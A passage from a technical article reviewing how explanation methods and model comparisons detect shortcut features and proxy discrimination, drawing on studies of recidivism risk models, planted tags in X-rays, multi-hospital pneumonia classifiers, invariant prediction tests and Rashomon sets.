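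Dong and Rudin recommend choosing a good model that does not rely on race, since the loss of accuracy is small by definition. But such a model may rely more on other features. If the two features in the linear example were race and prior convictions, removing race would increase the model's reliance on prior convictions by more than half.

### A reliable predictor can still be unacceptable

That shift matters if criminal records partly reflect how the police treat different groups. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have committed a crime. Of these, 60% will offend again, and 20% of the other half will offend, so 40% of each group will offend. Suppose also that the police catch 75% of past offenders in group A but 50% in group B.

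People with a criminal record now have a 60% risk of reoffending in both groups, and the risk would be the same in a county with different policing. The groups offend equally often, but a model that labels everyone with a record high-risk will give that label to 37.5% of group A and 25% of group B. Among people who will not reoffend, it mislabels 25% of group A and 17% of group B.

The model does not use group membership, so the marginal Shapley value of that feature is zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that, for a linear model with independent features, a protected attribute has a Shapley value of zero in every case if and only if the predictions are independent of it. The features here are correlated, so a Shapley value of zero does not guarantee that the predictions are independent of group membership.

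Leaving out group membership raises the risk estimates for people in group A without a record. Their risk of reoffending is 28%, compared with 33% for people in group B without a record, because more past offenders in group B escaped detection. But real datasets record arrests or convictions, not offenses. If the police catch new offenders at the same unequal rates, 30% of group A and 20% of group B will be rearrested. The most accurate model of rearrest would then rate people in group A as riskier than people in group B, whether or not they have a record. Testing the model in another county would not expose the problem if the police there behaved the same way.

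The choice of features affects who stays in jail, so this tie is not harmless. The objectionable feature may also predict just as well everywhere, so it is not a plain shortcut. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their two labels are not legally precise. Prior misdemeanor convictions, they note, can be part of a reasonable risk estimate and also a proxy for race, since arrest rates for minor and drug offenses differ disproportionately between racial groups. One argument for using prior convictions is that, unlike race, they reflect something a person did. Age doesn't reflect something a person did either, but Fisher and colleagues count it as admissible. Another analyst could move age to the other group of features, which would change both intervals.

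One fairness rule, conditional statistical parity, requires decisions to be independent of race among people who have the same values for a list of legitimate features. The result depends on that list. If it includes criminal records, the model in the example passes because it treats everyone with a record alike. The Rashomon set can show how much accuracy a court would lose by excluding a feature, but whether to exclude it is a legal and moral decision.

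Auditors also use the word "proxy" for an estimate of a person's race when the records lack it. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that such estimates can hide real disparities or create false signs of unfairness. These distortions come from errors in measuring race, and they can occur even if none of the audited model's features is a proxy for race.

### Auditing for proxies with one model's SHAP ranking

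Caraker and colleagues argue that SHAP rankings from a single model are unreliable evidence of proxy discrimination. In their example, a lender's model uses income bracket and zip code, which is correlated with race. An auditor finds that zip code is the third most important feature and suspects discrimination. Retraining the model with a new random seed might move zip code down to eighth place and income bracket up to third.

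By their theorem, when a proxy and another feature are correlated and similar in importance, the audit flags the proxy with probability one half, apart from a small correction. Two independent audits would therefore disagree about half the time. The proof relies on their earlier result that retraining is equally likely to rank two symmetric features in either order.

But the theorem's definition of "similar" covers many features that are not symmetric. With the usual threshold, the average scores can differ by up to 1.96 standard deviations of the difference between models. The flip-rate formula from the same paper, which assumes a normal distribution, gives very different results over that range:

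| Difference in average scores, in standard deviations | Models with the less common order | Chance that two audits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 5% |

The order of two correlated features is thus a coin flip only when their average scores are nearly equal. The paper's data support this narrower reading. Of 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, 1,097 had a difference below 1.96 standard deviations, and their average flip rate was about 18%. In a lending example with income and debt-to-income ratio, 20% of the reasons given to rejected applicants changed between models at a correlation of 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9. Zip code and income are not symmetric, so an exact coin flip would be unusual for them. Still, at a flip rate of 18%, two audits would disagree about 30% of the time, which is too often to base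 a finding of discrimination on one ranking.

Caraker and colleagues also calculate that an audit covering three protected attributes would get all three right only 12.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the three results are independent coin flips and that each pair of features has a correct order, but two features with equal average importance have no correct order.

Changing the random seed can change how much a model actually relies on the protected attribute, although Caraker and colleagues write that the audit's conclusion depends on the seed and not on that reliance. If zip code ranks third in one model and eighth in another, both audits may be right about their own model. Only the model the lender uses affects applicants, so an auditor investigating their treatment needs that model's own scores. An average over retrained models could show a tie between zip code and income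 even if the deployed model relied mainly on zip code.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not measure discrimination. In the policing example, group membership scores zero in every case, yet the model wrongly labels more people in group A. An auditor who knows applicants' race can compare error rates between groups, then search the Rashomon set for a model with similar accuracy and a smaller gap. If there is one, the lender can't justify the larger gap by saying accuracy requires it.

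## Medical images with a planted tag

Outsiders can't check explanations against the COMPAS formula because it is secret. To test whether explanations reveal shortcuts, researchers therefore plant a shortcut themselves, so that they know the right answer in advance. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In one version, they added a hospital's text tag to the hand X-rays of children in the "pre-puberty" group and trained neural networks to estimate bone age. A network could then recognize that group by the tag instead of the bones. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

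### Checking that a network uses the tag

Planting a tag doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance with a spurious score. They took untagged images that the network had not assigned to the tagged class $j$, added the tag, and counted how many moved into that class:

$$\text{score} = P\bigl(f(x_{\text{tagged}}) = j \mid f(x) \ne j\bigr).$$

If 180 of 200 X-rays move, the score is 0.9. A network counted as a shortcut model if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

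Calculating this score doesn't require an explanation. Anyone who suspects the tag can add it to some images and see whether the predictions change. Explanations are most useful when nobody suspects the tag yet, so the important test is whether they expose a signal the user doesn't know about.

### The explanations and the measures

The study tested three families of explanation. One consisted of four attribution methods, which score pixels: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one; and Guided Backprop, which keeps only positive signals when tracing the output back to the pixels.

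TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the planted signals and the regions a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each affects the network's error on the image being examined.

For each family, Adebayo and colleagues calculated three measures:

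- The known-signal measure compares a shortcut model's explanation of a tagged image with the correct explanation, which marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a shortcut model's explanation of an untagged image with a normal model's. A high value is bad, because a user who sees only untagged images would notice nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of a tagged image. A high value is bad, because the normal model appears to use the tag too.

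They measured the similarity between attributions with an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They counted 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

### Known signals and false alarms

The table shows how closely the attributions for hand X-rays matched a map that marks only the planted signal.

| Method | Tag, shortcut model | Tag, normal model | Blur, shortcut model |
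|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model did not. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map was closer to the tag-only map (0.76) than the shortcut model's was (0.71). A user who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model depends on it.

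Some of these apparent false alarms may reflect a real effect of the tag. The spurious score counts only changes of class, so a tag that lowered the probability of the right class from 95% to 70% would not register. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar case, a classifier of emotions in speech whose training recordings contained planted coughs. The explanations located the coughs well, with an accuracy of 0.92 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But a cough also had some importance for a classifier trained on the clean recordings, probably because coughs were rare in its training data.

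The similarity index is open to question. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same measures to simple artificial images and found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the maximum of 1. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images have a similarity near zero, so the score seems to depend on how researchers scale the heatmaps.

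TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. Influence functions also worked when the inspected image contained the signal, because more of the top-ranked training images then contained it too. However, a common check on influence functions is whether the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the inspected one. Shortcut models did better on this check than normal models because images that share a tag also share a class, and a user could take the better result as a sign of a sound model.

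### When the inspected images have no tag

A user who doesn't know about the tag may well look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the three families reliably exposes the shortcut in that case. For TCAV, the two models' scores on the ordinary medical concepts did not differ significantly.

The study's figures for attributions are harder to interpret. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods had a similarity of only 0.35–0.39 between the shortcut model and the normal one, which is weak by the study's own scale. But retraining can change a network's explanations even without a shortcut, and the study does not report how similar two normal models are. In practice, the user also has no normal model to compare with.

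Shapley values show why a tag's absence is hard to notice in an explanation. Suppose a tag appears in 10% of images and always adds $w$ to the output. Its marginal Shapley value is $0.9w$ in an image that has the tag and $-0.1w$ in one that doesn't. The attribution in an untagged image is one ninth as large in magnitude, and it falls on a patch where there is no tag to see.

Cardozo and colleagues found that a computer can sometimes detect such traces in heatmaps where people see no obvious difference. For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones, then trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of model had produced it. They tested the classifier on models it had not seen. On one set of artificial images, it was right at least 98% of the time, even for untagged images from classes unrelated to the signal. On another set, its accuracy for such images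 was only 59–69%.

Cardozo and colleagues present this as evidence that explanations can help detect unknown signals. But their classifier was trained on dozens of models that had the shortcut it was meant to detect. Someone who could build that training set would already know about the signal and could simply add it to some images.

### Signals that are hard to see

The attribution methods did much worse on the blurred background. Even when the network relied on the blur, the similarity between their maps and the correct map was only 0.13–0.35 across the three datasets. (Another table in the paper's appendix has values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the difference is unexplained.) TCAV also failed to detect the blur when tested for it directly.

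Heatmaps are hard to interpret partly because they show which regions of an image affect a network's output, but not which features of those regions matter. If a heatmap highlights the background of a dog photograph, the cause could be the blur, the grass or the lighting.

Searching for concepts automatically doesn't solve this. One method, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as candidate concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and that it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

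### How people used the explanations

An earlier study had given more encouraging results for attributions. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs in which they had placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them. For each of 15 attribution methods, they then compared the method's attributions with a map of the background, weighted by that method's attribution for the background alone. The similarities ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

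The choice of reference map affects these figures. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a map that marks the whole background equally, but the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two, VarGrad, scored highest against the weighted map. Still, most methods did mark the background.

People made limited use of this information. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the shortcut model did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly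 because those models gave wrong answers. A shortcut doesn't cause wrong answers while the correlation holds, so users don't get that warning.

The 2022 study repeated the exercise with 200 people and warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
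|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people without a warning somewhat less confident in the shortcut model, but their rating of 3 was only the midpoint of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the model. Participants who saw influence functions gave the normal model the same rating as the defective one, so their doubts did not help them tell the two apart.

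### When one method misses the signal

Two methods can disagree about a planted signal because one of them fails to find it. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and planted either a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark corner in up to 100% of the positive cases. They measured what share of the signal's pixels ranked in the top 10% of all pixels by attribution.

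SHAP found the tags extremely well but did poorly on the lines. It scores patches of neighboring pixels together, and a small tag is likely to fit inside one patch, while a long thin line passes through many. Attri-Net, a network that builds the explanation into the prediction, had the best overall results and was the only method to show the lines clearly. The measure favors small signals, because if a signal covers 20% of the image, at most half of it can be in the top 10% of pixels.

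Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the training data had contained the signal. That alone doesn't prove the method wrong, because Sun and colleagues scored only images whose prediction changed when they added the signal, even for networks trained on clean data. But Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that Guided Backprop's maps also hardly changed when they replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers. A method this insensitive to the network may highlight a sharp-edged tag in any X-ray, which would explain why Guided Backprop had both the highest known-signal score in the 2022 study and the highest score for the normal model.

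With two identical columns, several ways of dividing the credit were defensible. Here, a researcher can test an explanation by erasing only the lines, without relying on agreement between explanation methods. If the prediction changes, an explanation that gives the lines no credit is incomplete.

### Finding candidates and then testing them

Much of the work since 2022 treats finding suspicious features and testing whether a model uses them as separate steps. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends that clinicians list features that could occur alongside an outcome but could not plausibly cause it, and that developers then vary those features and observe the predictions. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) applies both steps to written chest X-ray reports. In the first step, it found that a classifier associated the phrase "chest examination"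 with healthy patients. Adding the phrase to every report, which doesn't change any diagnosis, lowered the share of abnormal cases that the classifier caught by 2.2%.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reduces the work of searching through images for artifacts. The software shows experts unusual images and concepts, and the experts decide which are artifacts. From a few confirmed examples, such as skin photographs that include a ruler, it learns a direction $h$ in the network's internal representation $a(x)$. It then ranks all other images by $h^\top a(x)$, so that annotators can first check the images most likely to contain the artifact and refine $h$.

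*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) does not need the experts. Its method looks for internal features shared by images of different classes to which a network gives the same label, then retrains the last layer not to rely on them. This requires images that the network gets wrong. If every tagged X-ray available comes from the pre-puberty group, the tag causes no errors and the method has little to learn from. The features it finds are also directions in the network, which a radiologist could not recognize. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's internal activity into recognizable concepts, often fail on unfamiliar kinds of data, according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026).

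*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for text. In its main example, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. It proposed 625 patterns, and ten remained after duplicates, faulty programs and weak correlations were removed. One was the presence of a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which multiplied the odds of the label "contradiction" by 2.86.

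A correlation in the data doesn't show that a model uses it. To test this, the method uses a language model to rewrite examples so that the pattern is gone but the correct label stays the same, then measures the change in the classifier's output. Removing negation words lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by an average of 7.9 percentage points. In a manual check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept their correct label.

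These tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT, a widely used language model, and six for its successor RoBERTa. Both models had learned from the same data, so analyzing the data could not have shown this difference. An explanation that credited a pattern in BERT but not in RoBERTa could be right about both models.

The remaining pattern, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, had the strongest correlation but failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava infer that the models don't use it. But removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation words. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

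The method has limits that matter for images. It can find only patterns that a short program can express, which excludes topic and style. It also often removes several patterns at once, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any one of them.

### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Adebayo and colleagues write that judging whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. A radiologist knows that a hospital's tag has no bearing on the age of a child's bones, but the heatmap does not contain that knowledge.

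UNMASK uses language models to make this judgment. In its test on film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "excellent" predicted the rating, yet removing them changed the classifier's output by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result because these words express what the task measures. But a rewrite that preserves a review's verdict presumably replaces "terrible" with something equally negative. If so, the test shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on that exact word, and it may still rely on other words of praise and blame.

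On a dataset of online comments, UNMASK confirmed that BERT's toxicity ratings depended on all ten patterns UNMASK had selected. Removing religious terms lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 percentage points, and removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 67. The method listed both patterns as spurious. The dependence on religious terms is a fault, because mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic. But many moderators would say the classifier should detect when a comment calls someone an idiot.

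## Chest X-rays from several hospitals

A network can recognize which hospital an X-ray came from even if nobody has planted a tag in the image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network that recognized the hospital could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well without using the lungs.

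Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training images | New images from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

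The pooled AUC of 0.931 is misleading. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it was hardly better within either hospital than a network trained there. The gain came from comparisons between hospitals. In about three quarters of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH. Recognizing the hospital is enough to order those pairs correctly, and ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

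The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is therefore mostly a sign that the first number was inflated. The pooled network did better in Indiana than the other two networks. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the pooled network there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

### What the heatmaps showed and what testing showed

The best evidence that the networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from is an experiment that didn't use attributions. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how unevenly the cases were split between the hospitals.

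| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better on new images from the two training hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. The intervals for Indiana are wide and overlap, so the decline there is less certain than the rise at the training hospitals.

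Attributions were a smaller part of the study. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps for this network often highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Because these heatmaps explain only the hospital classifier, they don't show that the pneumonia networks used the token.

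Covering the token would probably not have helped. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. That count may be too high, since each region in the network's last layer draws on a wide area of the image. The traces of a hospital are redundant features, so a heatmap of a pneumonia network could spread their importance so thinly over the whole image that no region looks suspicious.

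Shortcuts of this kind also exist within a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient group and 32.8% in the emergency group. The emergency department's scanners stored images with inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves.

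Attributions were more central to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), which examined the kind of network that other teams had reported to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), the study combined explanation methods with generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial images. The explanations showed that the COVID-19 networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. They failed when tested in new hospitals.

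DeGrave and colleagues blame how researchers collected the training data, which created almost ideal conditions for learning shortcuts. Zech and colleagues' most uneven training sets come close to such conditions. If every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, the source alone would determine the label.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough. An example from Zech and colleagues helps explain why. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. This works in any hospital that treats the condition the same way, but it fails on the patients who need the diagnosis, those who have just arrived in the emergency department without a tube. Testing at more hospitals cannot expose a shortcut that all of them share, but comparing treated and untreated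 patients within one hospital could expose it.

### Comparing a feature's relation to disease across hospitals

Suppose that at hospital A, 80% of patients with cloudy lungs have pneumonia, compared with 20% of patients with clear lungs, and that 80% of patients whose images carry the mark of a portable scanner have pneumonia, compared with 20% of patients whose images don't. A model could use either feature, and an explanation could rank either first. At hospital B, pneumonia is just as common and the figures for cloudy and clear lungs are the same, but 50% of patients have pneumonia whether or not their images carry the mark. The data from hospital B show that the mark is the spurious feature, which no amount of data from hospital A could show.

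Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a method in 2016, called invariant causal prediction. It assumes that the outcome depends on its causes, $X_C$, in the same way in every environment $e$:

$$P^{(e)}(Y \mid X_C) = P(Y \mid X_C).$$

The method predicts the outcome from every subset of the features and rejects a subset if its prediction errors are distributed differently in different environments. It then keeps the features that appear in every remaining subset. With 20 features there are about a million subsets. If two features are exact copies of a cause, the method keeps neither, because a subset that contains only one of them can still pass the test.

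The assumption fits X-rays poorly, because pneumonia causes cloudy lungs and not the other way round. Suppose that lungs look cloudy in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, at every hospital. A patient with cloudy lungs would then have an 81% chance of having pneumonia at Mount Sinai's rate of the disease, but a 9% chance at the NIH's. Invariant causal prediction would reject cloudy lungs as unstable, although the disease looks the same in both places. An analyst can avoid this mistake by checking how often cloudy lungs appear in patients with pneumonia and in patients without it, since those rates are the same at both hospitals. AUC also doesn't depend on how common pneumonia is, because it compares patients who have the disease with patients who don't.

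Sometimes the relation between a core feature and the label changes. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Cloudy lungs would therefore predict the label differently at Mount Sinai even if its patients and scanners were identical to those elsewhere. Researchers can't distinguish a changed definition from a shortcut using the numbers alone, so they have to find out how each hospital produced its labels.

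### The sensitivity ratio

Invariant causal prediction looks for causes in the data, but an auditor often has a finished model and wants to know which of its features are spurious. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test for this situation, the normalized sensitivity ratio. It needs the model, a label for each case's environment and data from at least three environments. Their data model is

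$$X_C^{(e)} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_C, \Sigma_C), \qquad X_S^{(e)} = \Gamma X_C^{(e)} + \beta_e + \xi, \qquad Y = w^\top X_C^{(e)} + \varepsilon.$$

The core features $X_C$ have the same distribution in every environment and determine the outcome, apart from noise. The spurious features $X_S$ depend on the core features through the matrix $\Gamma$, but each environment $e$ adds its own offset $\beta_e$. A badly calibrated scanner would add such an offset.

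To score feature $j$, the analyst picks one environment as a reference. For a case $x$ from another environment, the analyst replaces $x_j$ with a value $x'_j$ drawn from the reference, leaves the other features alone, and records how far the output of the model $f$ moves:

$$s_j(e) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x_{-j}, x'_j) - f(x)\bigr|.$$

The ratio is the variance of this sensitivity across the other environments, divided by its squared mean:

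$$\text{NSR}_j = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_e[s_j(e)]}{\bigl(\mathbb{E}_e[s_j(e)]\bigr)^2}.$$

For example, a linear model might give a weight of 1 to both a core feature and a spurious feature, each with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature has an offset of 0 at the reference hospital, 1 at the second hospital and 3 at the third. Replacing the core feature moves the output by 1.13 on average at both of the other hospitals, so its ratio is 0. Replacing the spurious feature moves the output by 1.40 on average at the second hospital and 3.02 at the third, so its ratio is 0.13. Doubling the weight would double both movements and leave the ratio unchanged.

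Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, under this data model, a linear predictor's ratio is zero for core features and positive for spurious ones, as long as the other environments are not all equally far from the reference. In simulations with at least five environments and offsets no smaller than the noise within each environment, the ratio separated the two kinds of feature perfectly. With ten environments, it also separated them almost perfectly for forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

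### What the ratio measures

In a linear model the weight cancels, so the ratio depends only on how the feature's distribution differs between hospitals. An analyst could calculate it without the model or the diagnoses. It therefore doesn't measure how much the model relies on a feature, and it identifies spurious features only if they are the ones whose distributions differ.

That condition can fail in two ways. If one hospital has older patients, age will get a positive ratio even if its effect on the disease is the same everywhere. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise analysts to check first that the likely core features have stable averages. The opposite error occurs when a spurious feature's relation to the disease reverses between hospitals. Suppose a mark appears on half of the images at every hospital, but on the sick patients at some hospitals and the healthy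 patients at others. Its distribution is the same everywhere, so a linear model's ratio for it is zero. Measuring the model's accuracy at each hospital separately would reveal the reversal.

A feature's average absolute SHAP value or its permutation importance, calculated separately in each environment, can take the place of $s_j(e)$ in the formula. For a fixed linear model, the background or permuted values have to come from the reference hospital. If each hospital's images serve as their own background, an offset moves the feature and its average by the same amount, so it cancels out of the model's marginal Shapley values. Permuting a feature within each hospital has the same problem. Either way, a spurious feature that differs between hospitals only by an offset would get a ratio of zero, like a core feature.

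The results on real data are weak. Vlontzos and colleagues divided two years of hourly bicycle rentals into five environments by month and counted eight of the 12 features as causal. Among the seven features that looked most causal, the SHAP and permutation versions had an average precision of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for features chosen at random. On wine quality, with six causal features out of 11, the best versions reached 0.57, compared with 0.55 by chance.

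The bicycle data also violate the method's central assumption. Temperature is one of the eight causal features, but its average differed between environments by 6 to 9 °C, so the method should misclassify it. The experiment also wasn't a clean test of a finished model, because the permutation version used a separate random forest for each environment, and the SHAP version worked well only after the researchers limited how closely the model could fit the data.

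### Too few hospitals, or the wrong ones

With two hospitals, the ratio is zero for every feature, because one hospital is the reference and the single value left has no variance. Three hospitals can also be too few. If the offsets are 0 at the reference and 1 and −1 at the others, those two are equally far from the reference, so the spurious feature's ratio is also zero. In simulations, changing the −1 to −0.4 restored perfect detection.

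Small offsets are hard to detect because the ratio shrinks with their fourth power, so halving a small offset divides the ratio by about 16. Features that mix core and spurious information are also hard to detect. In an X-ray, a region could contain both a diseased lung and the brightness of a particular scanner, and the diseased lung would dilute the shift.

Other methods miss different cases. Invariant risk minimization trains models to use relations that hold in all environments. Vlontzos and colleagues turned its training penalty into a test for single features. In theory, this test detects a spurious feature with offsets of 1, −1 and 0, which the ratio misses when the third environment is the reference, but misses one with offsets of −1, 1 and 1, which the ratio detects. A similar test based on invariant causal prediction should detect both, but it was unreliable with only three to five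 environments (AUC 0.68 to 0.86).

If two columns are identical at every hospital, every comparison gives the same result for both. Adding another hospital helps tell them apart only if the columns differ there.

### Small shifts and large ones

An analyst without data from other hospitals might test explanations by changing the data slightly. Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, did this with a classifier of small photographs. As they added noise to the test images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.9%, but their ranking of the features did not change. Such a test reveals little about shortcuts, because random noise doesn't change which features occur with which label. The theory behind their score assumes a fixed distribution, and they leave tests on other kinds of data to future work.

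Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that a whole Rashomon set is also stable under small shifts. They assume that the distribution of the inputs changes from $D$ to $D'$ while the outcome keeps the same relation to the inputs, and that the change is small:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, D') \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{8}.$$

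KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a shift this small changes any model's average loss by at most $\epsilon/4$. At worst, a model that started within $\epsilon/2$ of the best gets worse by $\epsilon/4$ while another model improves by $\epsilon/4$, so it stays within $\epsilon$ of the best.

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the theorem allows a divergence of at most 0.00005 between the old and new data. If two yes-or-no columns were identical in the old data, they could differ in only about one row in 20,000 of the new data. The shift would exceed that limit almost as soon as the choice of scanner stopped tracking the disease.

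Hsu and colleagues also altered up to 6% of the records in four datasets, and more than 80% of the models stayed in the Rashomon set. But they widened the tolerance by twice the share of altered records, so a 6% change increased the allowed gap between a model's error and the best model's error by 12 percentage points.

The result is still useful to a hospital that discovers a shortcut in its model. As long as the data have shifted only slightly, the hospital's existing set of good models remains good, so it can search that set for one that doesn't use the shortcut before training a new model.

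Larger shifts can separate models that no test in the original setting could distinguish. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, researchers trained 100 neural network policies to imitate the same expert, changing only the random seed. Each policy controlled a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Eighty-two of the policies behaved identically and always finished, though many ranked the features differently. The researchers then gave five of these 82 more jobs. The table shows each policy's probability of finishing.

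| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies when familiar cases occur in slightly different proportions. One of the taxi's inputs is the number of jobs it has completed, and in a longer shift that number reaches values that never occurred in training. The training data didn't constrain what the policies would do at those values.

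A majority vote was safer than picking one of the five policies at random, because the vote still finished seven jobs every time. With eight jobs, the vote always failed, but policy 2 sometimes succeeded. The researchers did not examine whether the feature rankings could have predicted which policy would last longest.

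## Birds and backgrounds: training models to disagree

The taxi policies differed by chance, but researchers can also make models differ on purpose to find out which features the training data would allow a model to use. Much of this work uses Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds placed on photographs of landscapes, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background (water or land) matches the type of bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%).

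A network that used only the background would be about 95% accurate on similar images, so researchers report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and give the accuracy for the group where the network does worst.

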